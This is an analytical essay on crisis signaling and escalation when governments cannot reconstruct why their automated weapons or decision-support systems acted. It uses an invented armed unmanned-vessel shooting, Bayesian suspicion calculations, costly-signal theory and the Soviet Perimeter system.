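# Crisis Signaling When a State Cannot Reconstruct Its Automated Systems' Choices

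## Crisis signals, and what it means to lack an account of a machine's choice

In crisis signaling, governments use military moves and statements to show each other what they want and how far they would go to get it. A crisis here is a confrontation in which leaders think war is possible and have little time to decide. Each government watches the other's ships, aircraft and alert levels and treats them as evidence of intent. In doing so, it assumes that the other government knows, or can find out, why its forces acted. People seldom state this assumption because until recently it was nearly always safe, but automated weapons and automated analysis make it less so.

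Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea. One of them patrols it with an armed unmanned vessel, and one night the vessel fires on the other state's patrol boat, killing several of the crew. The other state's leader calls to ask whether anyone ordered the attack. The truthful answer is that nobody did, and that the state operating the vessel does not know why it fired.

The incident is invented, but navies are already taking unmanned vessels to sea. The US Navy first deployed one with a carrier strike group in October 2026 (Naval Today, *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time*, 2026). Some weeks earlier, it had ordered 30 medium-sized ones (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, 2026). The deployment led the trade publisher Shephard to ask, in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, what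 such craft would do if the ship controlling them were lost.

### What the caller wants to know

A signal is an act or statement meant to tell another state something about one's intentions or resolve. If the government had ordered the shot, it would have been a signal, a brutal warning to keep out of these waters. Nobody ordered it, so it carried no message. To the other government, the two cases look alike. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could lead to catastrophe, treats this as a general feature of military settings, where others can mistake an error for a deliberate act.

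Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that people also tend to assume intention even where none exists, and that signaling theorists from Thomas Schelling to Robert Jervis built their work around what leaders intend and perceive. In its example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's main problem was to judge how far the Soviet Union would go, which he could not determine by counting the missiles in Cuba.

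Even moves that a government ordered can be hard for others to interpret. In May 2024, China held large exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua writes that other governments could plausibly see the exercises as political signaling, coercion, deterrence, or preparation for war. Presumably someone in Beijing knew which it was. In the patrol-boat case, nobody in either capital knows why the vessel fired, so the caller could not learn the reason even from a spy with full access to the other government.

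The government that receives the call is trying to protect two things, credibility and reassurance. Credibility is how far the target of a threat or promise believes that the state that made it would carry it out. Reassurance means convincing another state that one does not intend to attack it, or that one will spare it if it complies. A threat usually needs both. "Stay out or we will shoot" works only if the other side believes that the shooting would follow and that staying out would prevent it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, makes this point about regional nuclear powers. It says that deterrence can hold only if an enemy is reasonably confident that US forces will respect the critical limits as long as the enemy does.

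### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what the participants consider significant, a state can cross one without noticing.

In the familiar case of deliberate escalation, a government takes a step it knows will raise the stakes, in order to gain an advantage, avoid losing, or send a message. RAND's examples include Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

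Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but crosses a line that it did not know mattered to the other side. The idea owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a large conventional war could drive leaders toward decisions they neither intended nor wanted to make. He worried that in a European war, NATO would have sound conventional reasons to suppress Soviet air-defense radars and hunt Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. Together, these operations might convince Moscow that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate and should use its nuclear weapons while it still could. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, distinguished this path from both "mindless accident" and a deliberate preference for nuclear war. RAND's main historical case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. Beijing had tried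 to convey that it would intervene if UN forces kept advancing north, but its message was too subtle, and it did not realize that Washington had missed it.

Accidental escalation results from an act that no responsible leader ordered. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

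The distinction matters because each mechanism has a different remedy. RAND's remedy for deliberate escalation is deterrence, which means convincing the other side that the step would hurt it or achieve nothing. Threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not realize it faces a choice and first needs to learn where the line is. Preventing accidents requires better control over one's own forces, through more reliable equipment for mechanical failures, training for human error, and clearer instructions for units that misunderstand what their leaders want. The remedies can also conflict. Measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely, and measures that calm an adversary may look like a reluctance to fight.

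The patrol-boat shooting looks like an accident, and it was one if a sensor failed or the software misidentified the boat. But the government did send out an armed vessel with permission to fire in some circumstances. The patrol boat may have crossed a distance limit that officials had set on purpose and never announced, which would make the episode closer to Posen's inadvertent escalation. Or the vessel may have followed instructions that its designers had written for different waters, which would resemble a crew misunderstanding its orders. Classifying the incident, and so choosing the remedy, requires knowing why the vessel fired.

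### Three things a government may not know

The sentence "we do not know what happened" can cover three separate gaps, and in ordinary speech they run together.

One question is about authorization, or whether anyone ordered the act. A government can usually settle this by checking its own orders and questioning its commanders. The question is less clear-cut with automated systems, because a standing permission to fire at a class of targets is a kind of order, given in advance by someone who did not have this particular boat in mind. Still, officials can establish that no person selected the patrol boat and approved the shot.

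Another gap concerns what the system sensed and did. Gaps of this kind are much older than computers. Nobody has established who fired the first shot at Lexington in 1775, though neither commander ordered it. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, two American destroyers defended themselves for hours against an attack that never took place, and the United States launched air strikes in response. Autonomous weapons can create such gaps in a new way. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) discusses a drone developer's claim that around mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent out ten drones that cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Mako observes that weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes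 an attack hard to review and easy to deny.

The remaining gap is the reason the system produced this act and not another. Full reconstruction means recovering, after the event, what the system sensed, what it did, and why.

A state can know whether anyone authorized a shot and exactly what happened, and still not know why its system fired. Suppose the vessel's recorder survives intact. It holds the radar track, the camera frames, the label "hostile" that the recognition software attached to the boat, a confidence score of 0.93, and the time of the fire command. The vessel's rules permitted fire above 0.90. Investigators know that no person approved the shot, and they can replay the encounter second by second. They could give the caller the entire file, but it does not show what pushed the score above 0.90. It might have been the boat's spe, glare on the water, a tarpaulin shaped like a gun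 mount, or some regularity in the training data that no human would think to look for. So they cannot predict which other boats would draw fire, or in what conditions.

Whether investigators end up in this position depends a good deal on how the software works. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, contrasts rule-based systems, whose outputs follow from long chains of if-then statements, with machine learning, in which a model derives its outputs from patterns in data. An engineer can in principle trace a rule-based output back to the rule that produced it. A learned model often has no such rule, which makes it opaque. People can see its inputs and outputs, but nobody can reliably state the reasons for a given output. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a paper on how people should work with such systems, argues that users cannot easily follow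 why an opaque system reaches its output, and possibly cannot do so even in theory. It adds that tools that attach explanations to outputs can leave the system just as opaque in practice.

A human gunner might also give a poor account of why he fired, because he may lie, forget, or not know. But his superiors can question him, and the other government can judge his answer against its long experience of how frightened young men with weapons behave. Neither government has much comparable experience with a recognition model.

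### Where the automation sits

On an unmanned vessel, the automation is in the weapon itself and can use force directly in response to sensor data. US Defense Department usage separates a human "in the loop", who must select and authorize each target, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an attack but whose approval the system does not need. The invented vessel has at most a human on the loop. Weapons that can attack without human approval have probably reached combat by 2026, though the evidence is contested. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. It bases this on the drones' behavior in flight and on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted ones, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to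 run recognition software. However, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, a 2026 report that also draws on CSIS work, states that systems that find, select and engage targets on their own do not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, and warns against reading "unmanned" as "autonomous".

Automation can also supply the analysis that officials rely on. The most widespread arrangement is the decision-support system, software that analyzes or recommends while a person formally decides. The US military's Maven Smart System, which fuses data streams and speeds up targeting, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, and a Pentagon official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. If an officer had fired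 on the patrol boat because such a system flagged it as an attacker, officials could tell the caller "yes, we ordered it" and name the person who did. But the officer's reason would be that the software had flagged the boat, and officials might not be able to explain why it did. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. Horowitz expects the bias to be worst early in a technology's life, when users overestimate how well it works.

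The rarest use of automation is a retaliation system that leaders set up in advance so that a response will follow an attack even if they are dead or out of contact. The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter. In most accounts, it would detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff and wait for a response; if none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven nuclear-armed governments that have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have not agreed on definitions or limits for the use of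 AI in nuclear operations.

### Three questions for the evidence

If a government cannot explain why its own vessel fired, its threats may carry less weight because it seems not to control the force behind them. They could also carry more weight because the waters have become dangerous to enter. These effects may differ for a weapon, an analysis tool and a retaliation system.

The leader on the telephone would like to say that no attack is under way and that this will not happen again. Withdrawing every such vessel would support both statements, even without an explanation of the shot. If the vessels stay at sea, the promise that this will not happen again is a prediction about software whose behavior the government has just failed to explain. Past incidents offer some evidence about how much an explanation adds and whether an adversary would believe a true one.

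*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that unwanted escalation could result from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any machine deciding to start a war. In one scenario Phua describes, a state that is unsure what an event means takes sensible precautions, such as raising readiness or consulting allies, and the other side reads them as preparation for an attack. Analysts at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) add that escalation tends to reinforce itself whatever its cause, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

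History, however, offers few examples of wars that leaders did not authorize, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted in a discussion of incidents in the South China Sea. CNAS calls such wars "inadvertent", a broader use of the term than Posen's. Leaders have responded to a great many accidents without going to war. But in nearly all of those cases a person had pulled the trigger or misread the screen, and it is uncertain how far the record applies to acts that nobody can explain. There is little direct evidence. Horowitz writes that AI integration in the nuclear domain is at too early a stage to assess empirically, so most of the relevant evidence comes from neighboring cases: older automated systems, human errors, experiments and games.

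## What an adversary can infer from an act its sender cannot explain

Some of the evidence that governments gather about each other deserves more trust than the rest. The political scientist Robert Jervis sorted it into signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). In *Robert Jervis*, a profile of his work, Snyder explains that signals come "on the cheap", while an index is evidence that is too hard to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. An ambassador's assurance that naval patrols are peaceful is a signal. If the same navy is stocking ammunition and clearing its hospital wards, observers will treat that as an index, because a navy that had no intention of fighting would be unlikely to do these things.

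Killing foreign sailors would normally count as an index too, because anyone who does something that dangerous presumably means it. In the patrol-boat case the act was just as dangerous, but no official weighed the danger before the unmanned vessel fired. The shot still shows how the recognition software behaves and that officials were willing to send an armed vessel to sea with software that could do this, which the other government may fairly hold against them. It does not show whether those officials want a fight, which is what the caller wanted to find out. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, describes opacity as a basic obstacle to deterrence because it interferes with judging capability, intent and credibility.

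### Private information, and information that nobody has

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the most influential account of why such judgments go wrong, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome in advance and avoid the cost of war. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

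Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree this badly only if they have private information, with each knowing things about their own state's strength or resolve that the other does not. Private information alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the leaders could share what they know, but each also has reasons to misrepresent it. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight to get better terms, or hide it to avoid looking like the aggressor.

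Suppose state A is about to seize disputed territory, and state B announces beforehand what it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whatever its real intentions, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. This is the problem with cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. In 1914, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, but they had no good way to know whether to believe the answers.

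Both accounts assume that the sender knows its own intentions and controls its own acts. Fearon says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for the subject. In his model, the state has a definite willingness to fight, its leaders know what it is, and its forces do what the leaders decide. Jervis's indices depend on a similar assumption, since behavior reveals an actor's intentions only if those intentions helped produce it.

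In the patrol-boat case, whether anyone ordered the shot is private information in Fearon's sense. The government that owns the vessel knows the answer and has a strong incentive to deny an order if there was one. But neither government knows why the vessel fired, so even an honest sender could not reveal the reason.

Shared ignorance need not lead to war. Fearon cites the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If both governments accepted, say, a one-in-ten chance of another such shooting this month, they could treat it somewhat like bad weather, by keeping their boats further apart and agreeing on compensation. The danger comes from the combination of the two gaps, because a government that does not know why its vessel fired and one that is hiding an order will both tell the caller that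 they cannot explain it.

An adversary may be able to inspect software in a way it cannot inspect a human commander. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 paper on computer attacks, suggests that a defender who had captured the attacking program, or had a similar one, could examine it to find out how it would respond to various provocations. In principle, the sender could give the caller a copy of the vessel's software to test in the same way. The paper adds that the findings may be of little use once the owner updates the program.

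### Costly signals from a government that cannot vouch for its forces

If words alone are not credible, a government can try to send a costly signal, which is one that a state without the claimed intention would find too costly to send. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) stresses that the cost has to fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender and need not fall on the honest one. Ideally, the signal would cost an honest state nothing.

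*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costly signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The sender incurs sunk costs up front and cannot recover them. It incurs tied-hands costs later, and only if it fails to keep its word. Installment costs also come later, but the sender incurs them whatever it does. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them by following through. Real actions usually combine several kinds. When the United States sets up a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for one NATO base.

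Sunk costs are still mostly informative when a state cannot explain its automated systems' choices. They show what leaders are prepared to spend, and leaders can know their own priorities without understanding their software. A government that keeps an expensive fleet in disputed waters shows that it cares about those waters. The spending is evidence about whether it controls the fleet only if the money goes toward control. A brief by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI and gives large investments in testing facilities as an example of a sunk cost.

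Malfunctions do the most damage to tied-hands signals, which work by exposing the sender to a penalty if it breaks its word. Suppose a government publicly promises that its vessels will never fire first, and would lose much of its reputation and domestic support if one did. A government that means to keep the promise has a 1% chance of breaking it through a malfunction, while one that means to break it has a 50% chance of doing so. The expected penalty is then fifty times as large for the dishonest government, so the other side can infer something about the government's intentions from the fact that it made the promise. If malfunctions break the honest government's promise 10% of the time, the ratio falls to five. Honest governments also become less willing to promise, since they may be punished for something they did not choose. And if the public accepts "the machine did it" as an excuse,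 the penalty shrinks for dishonest governments as well.

Threats raise the same problem. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels programmed to attack anything that comes within a set distance. In one version, called "Tripwire Bluff", the defender has convinced the attacker that the vessels will reliably fire, but the vessels have done badly in tests or have never been tested. If they are untested, the defender, unlike an ordinary bluffer, may not know whether it is bluffing. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) notes that threats of automated retaliation take the logic of tied hands furthest, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found some evidence that such threats can coerce.

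A government can avoid part of this problem by making promises about what its officials will do rather than what its machines will do. For example, it can choose whether to keep a pledge to put a crew on every armed vessel, so the penalty for breaking that pledge still falls mainly on governments that break it deliberately.

Installment costs look the most useful for reassurance. Keeping crews aboard, or paying for outside monitoring every month, gives the other side fresh evidence each time without anyone having to explain the original shot. CSET's example is sustained verification of AI systems. But the sender may stop these measures. Quek points out that installments of this kind may need a tied-hands commitment behind them. Here, that commitment would at least concern human conduct.

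Reducible costs also remain fairly reliable signals. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the US base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. Both steps would make a war less painful for the United States without making victory more likely, so they made sense for a government that really might fight. The hospital report was among the last intelligence Nikita Khrushchev received before he proposed a settlement. For AI, CSET lists investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. A government that wants to control its vessels recovers the money through better control, while one that plans to blame the software would be paying for models that could expose it.

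Experiments generally support the idea that costs make threats more believable, though the effect can depend on the type and size of the cost. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory, and varied the cost of the signal between 0, 2 and 10 on a ten-point scale. Reducible costs raised credibility at both 2 and 10, while sunk, tied-hands and installment costs raised it only at 10. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed decision makers from the Israeli Knesset and found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how they judged resolve. Quek's participants knew the exact cost of each signal and had no reason to think that the threatening country's forces might act on their own, so the results are a best case for states with opaque weapons.

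Opacity probably does more harm to reassurance than to threats. Yoder argues that reassurance is already the harder task, partly because the available gestures often leave an honest state exposed. Withdrawing the vessels would reassure the caller but leave the waters unguarded. Observers also struggle to tell which dispute a hostile act was about, and a state with hostile aims will want the act to seem to be about an issue the other side cares little about. Claiming a malfunction is the extreme case, because the state then denies that the act was about any dispute. Lonergan adds that autonomy may make threats more credible but undermine reassurance, because the adversary may doubt that officials can take back a decision they have delegated.

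### How far suspicion should rise, and what brings it down

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show more exactly what the caller should believe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the shooting the caller thinks there is a 10% chance that the other government has ordered an attack. If it has, there is a 50% chance of a strike like this one. If it has not, there is a 1% chance that the vessel would carry out such a strike anyway.

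In 1,000 such nights, an order would be given on 100 and lead to 50 strikes. On the other 900, malfunctions would cause 9 strikes. Of the 59 strikes, 50 would be deliberate, so the caller should be 85% confident that this one was. If the vessel were instead known to strike on 10% of nights without an order, malfunctions would cause 90 strikes. Only 50 of the 140 strikes would then be deliberate, and the caller's confidence should be 36%.

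Suspicion after a strike depends on how the chance of an attack order compares with the chance of a malfunction. No navy would knowingly send out a vessel that fired on innocent boats one night in ten, but attack orders are also rarer than that. If an order and a malfunction each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the other figure is unchanged, suspicion is about 33%.

The calculation is easier to extend in odds. Before the strike, the odds of an order are 1 to 9. A strike is 50 times as likely with an order as without one, so the odds afterwards are 50 to 9, which is the 85% above. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the government gave the order, divided by the chance of seeing it if the government did not.

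If a guilty government would say "It was an accident" just as readily as an innocent one, the statement does not change the odds, and suspicion stays at 85%. A denial can still be somewhat informative because some attacks are meant as open warnings, and a warning is not much use if the government behind it disowns it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows more generally that costless statements can carry information when a state has its own reasons not to misrepresent itself, for instance because a threat might wreck the wider relationship. If half of all deliberate strikes came from governments that would admit to them, a denial would cut suspicion from 85% to 74%. It would not help distinguish an accident from an attack by a government that wanted to stay hidden.

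Evidence is more persuasive if a guilty government would struggle to produce it. Suppose innocent governments can produce a certain kind of record, such as logs and sensor data that fit a malfunction, 90% of the time, while guilty ones can produce it 20% of the time, by forgery or luck. Producing the record lowers the adversary's estimate of the probability of guilt from 85% to 55%. If the system is so opaque that innocent governments can produce a convincing record only 30% of the time, the same record lowers the estimate only to 79%.

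A missing record is also weaker evidence of guilt when most innocent governments can't produce one either. Suspicion then rises only from 85% to 86%, whereas it climbs to 98% when nearly every innocent government can produce a record. The table repeats the calculation for the less reliable vessel. All the calculations assume that guilty governments produce a convincing record 20% of the time.

| What the caller has to go on | Suspicion if unordered strikes occur on 1% of nights | Suspicion if they occur on 10% of nights |
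|---|---|---|
| The strike alone, or with a denial any guilty government would make | 85% | 36% |
| A record that 90% of innocent governments could produce | 55% | 11% |
| A record that 30% of innocent governments could produce | 79% | 27% |
| No record, where 90% of innocent governments could produce one | 98% | 82% |
| No record, where 30% of innocent governments could produce one | 86% | 39% |

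Opacity therefore makes the caller's belief harder to change in either direction. A record can still help exonerate a government if innocent governments are much more likely to produce it than guilty ones are to fake it. If innocent governments could produce a record only 30% of the time but guilty ones could fake it just 1% of the time, producing it would lower the caller's suspicion from 85% to 16%. This suggests that making records hard to forge could matter more than making every system explainable.

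Actual leaders may be more suspicious than the arithmetic justifies, because people tend to assume that harm was intended. According to Snyder, this is one of the biases that Jervis identified.

### Unreliability as an excuse and as cover

In the right-hand column of the table, an accident seems less likely to start a war because a government whose vessels are known to misfire has a believable excuse. The excuse works only if the other side already knew the vessels were unreliable. A government that first mentions this after the shooting is making a claim that any government could make, whether or not it was true. Publishing poor test results in peacetime would be more convincing, but it would also reveal to every adversary that the vessels may not work.

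The same unreliability makes real warnings harder to recognize. If the government orders a shot to mark a line in the water, the other side thinks there is only a 36% chance that anyone meant it. A second shot would raise that to 74% if malfunctions were independent, but a software fault can easily repeat, so the increase would probably be smaller. The government may then feel it has to use more force to be understood.

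Uncertainty about who attacked also gives aggressors cover. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and has only a noisy signal of who struck, or whether anyone did. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then become more aggressive themselves because they can hide behind the most likely suspect. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

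The model does not include malfunctioning weapons, but a machine with a reputation for malfunctioning could serve the same purpose as North Korea did in that case. Its government could blame it for a deliberate attack, and retaliation cannot deter a machine. One of the paper's examples is similar, except that the victim supplied the wrong explanation. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians blamed the failures on faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

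Cover also undermines the excuse over time. If aggressors notice that unreliable vessels get the benefit of the doubt, more of them will order attacks, so the prior chance of an order will rise. In the example with the less reliable vessel, raising that chance from 10% to 25% raises suspicion after a strike from 36% to 63%. At a prior of about 53%, suspicion is back to 85%, and the excuse is no more believable than it was for the reliable vessel.

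Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that some other improvements in attribution, including the pursuit of too much certainty, can weaken it. This raises a problem for proposals that governments wait for a full technical account before responding. If a victim never acts without a conclusive record, an attacker can avoid a response by making sure the record is inconclusive.

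### The point at which suspicion leads to retaliation

Whether the caller retaliates depends on the stakes as well as on how strongly it suspects a deliberate attack. Suppose retaliation brings a gain of G if the attack was deliberate and a loss of L if the other government ordered nothing. If p is the probability that the attack was deliberate, retaliation is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when p is above L / (G + L). This threshold is 50% when L equals G, 75% when L is three times G, and 90% when L is nine times G.

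With these thresholds, opacity harms an innocent government when the victim is fairly ready to retaliate, but can protect it when the victim is very reluctant. For the more reliable vessel, the strike alone leads to retaliation if the victim's threshold is 75%. An innocent government with an understandable system can prevent this by producing the record, which brings suspicion down to 55%. If the system is opaque, suspicion is still 79% after the government produces the record, and the victim retaliates anyway. If the threshold is 90%, the strike alone does not lead to retaliation. An innocent government that fails to produce a record then faces retaliation if its systems are understandable, because suspicion rises to 98%, but not if they are opaque, because suspicion reaches only 86%.

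The calculation assumes that the victim wants to punish only deliberate attacks. Some victims might retaliate against a government for letting a machine make lethal decisions at all, a reaction Just Security mentions among security experts. A record showing that the attack was an accident would not dissuade these victims.

In Aambø's (2026) *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, a would-be attacker gains B if it attacks and nobody retaliates, and loses C if somebody does. It attacks when the chance of retaliation is below B / (B + C). If B and C are equal, the victim has to retaliate at least half the time to deter it. A victim that raises its threshold for retaliation to avoid punishing accidents also becomes less likely to answer a real attack, and its chance of retaliating may fall below the level needed for deterrence.

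Aambø studies this trade-off for alliances that vote on whether to retaliate. Suppose each of four allies has an 80% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 20% chance after a false one. If a single vote is enough, they answer 99.8% of real attacks but also 59% of false ones. If three votes are required, they answer 82% of real attacks and 3% of false ones. Requiring all four cuts the share of false attacks answered to 0.2%, but the alliance then answers only 41% of real attacks, too few to deter the attacker with equal stakes.

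The large apparent benefit of requiring three votes out of four depends on the allies making their mistakes independently. Aambø's simulations also tend to favor majority rule, but Aambø admits that independent mistakes are highly unlikely in practice. If an opaque system did something unexplained, all four allies would be looking at the same evidence and could easily misread it in the same way, so four votes might protect them little better than one.

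### Judging motive from the political context

A diplomat might object that no serious leader draws conclusions from a single shot at sea. Leaders look at what the other government has been demanding, whether it is mobilizing its reserves, who leads it and what that leader has done before. On this view, an unexplained act matters much less than the arithmetic implies.

Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology*, a Cold War paper on American intelligence practice, distinguishes tactical warning, which relies entirely on mechanical detection devices, from strategic warning, which draws on estimates of enemy intentions and much other data. Strategic warning analysts would never have treated one radar track as proof of a plan. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organizational habits lead a country's leaders and its intelligence services to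 find different indicators credible.

In Bayesian terms, the context sets the caller's prior, which strongly affects what the caller infers. If the caller initially puts the chance of an attack order at 1%, a strike by the more reliable vessel raises it to only 34%. If the caller starts at 50%, the same strike raises it to 98%. Bayesian theory does not determine which starting point is right. Jervis argues in *Rational Deterrence* that rational theories in general take actors' beliefs as given, and that only empirical research can supply them. Different priors may explain why friendly governments forgive each other for shootings that might start a war between rivals.

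The objection is weaker in a crisis, when the prior is already high enough for one incident to push it past a threshold and there may be little time to gather other evidence. Leaders also judge a strange event against its context, which includes military behavior such as patrol patterns, radar activity and alert levels. As more of this behavior becomes automated, some of it may be unexplained too.

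Tension may also change the machines' behavior. In a crisis, vessels meet more foreign boats at closer range, and commanders may loosen the rules for opening fire, so the chance of an unordered strike rises along with the chance of an ordered one. Suppose a crisis raises the prior from 10% to 30% and the rate of unordered strikes from 1% to 10%. Suspicion after a strike should then be 68%. A caller who raised the prior but still used the peacetime rate of unordered strikes would put it at 96%.

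## Threats handed over to machines

A government that has lost control of its weapons will struggle to reassure anyone, but others may take its threats more seriously, for reasons strategists had worked out by 1960.

Suppose a nuclear power threatens to go to war over a small ally. If the enemy could still retaliate after a first strike, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, and the enemy can see that the leader will want to back out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) proposed a way around this problem that he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The government takes steps, such as putting its forces on high alert, that could lead to war even if nobody chooses it, so it need not claim that it would choose war. The enemy must then decide how much of that risk to accept.

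The usual illustration of a threat that cannot be withdrawn is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so an opponent who sees this must swerve to avoid a crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies the idea to automated nuclear launch. It notes that older ways of tying a leader's hands, such as public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, still leave a person who must decide to launch and might refuse. A computer launches when its program's conditions are met, whatever the consequences. The extreme case is the doomsday machine in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody can switch off and which destroys life on Earth in response to a nuclear attack.

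Schelling saw a problem with threatening certain disaster. A threat may fail whatever its size, for instance because the message never arrives or the target has already committed itself. Suppose the target gains 1 by defying the threat and loses 9 if punished, so any chance of punishment above 10% should deter it. The threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 9 if it has to punish, and there is a 20% chance that the threat fails regardless. Threatening certain punishment is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening a punishment only slightly more than 10% likely is worth about 0.62.

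In this example, the threatener sets the odds. The owner of an opaque machine also gambles, but does not know the odds and cannot reliably adjust them.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has criticized the assumption that leaders lose control of events in a crisis. According to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum on international security, he warned that talk of "great impersonal forces" comforts politicians who want to escape responsibility. The warning also applies to automated threats because, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge, people must design and activate such a system and may be able to override it.

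### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the closest any state is known to have come to a doomsday machine. It was "partially automatic" and went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Blair (1993) described it in detail in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, based on interviews with people who had designed and operated it.

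According to Blair, the Soviet General Staff first had to activate the system. In a crisis, it would send a message to a radio bunker, probably one about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it allowed the bunker to operate without further orders. Equipment there could detect a break in communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby. If it detected both, it would assemble a launch order with the unlock codes and transmit it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Communications rockets at those sites would record the order, launch themselves, and broadcast it to the missile fields below during a flight of about 30 minutes. The missiles would then fire without any help from their crews.

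Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker did. Blair says the system needed a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in the bunker, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts three duty officers there. According to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, the system would check its link to the General Staff before transferring authority. If the link still worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that surviving officials could order retaliation themselves. If the link had failed, authority would pass to the bunker immediately.

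Perimeter was close to a doomsday machine if the officers only followed a procedure. If they had a real choice, it was a drastic way of delegating the launch decision to junior officers, and the threat depended on what a few people would do after the ground shook and the line to Moscow went dead. They might have refused to launch after a real attack, but they might also have recognized a false alarm.

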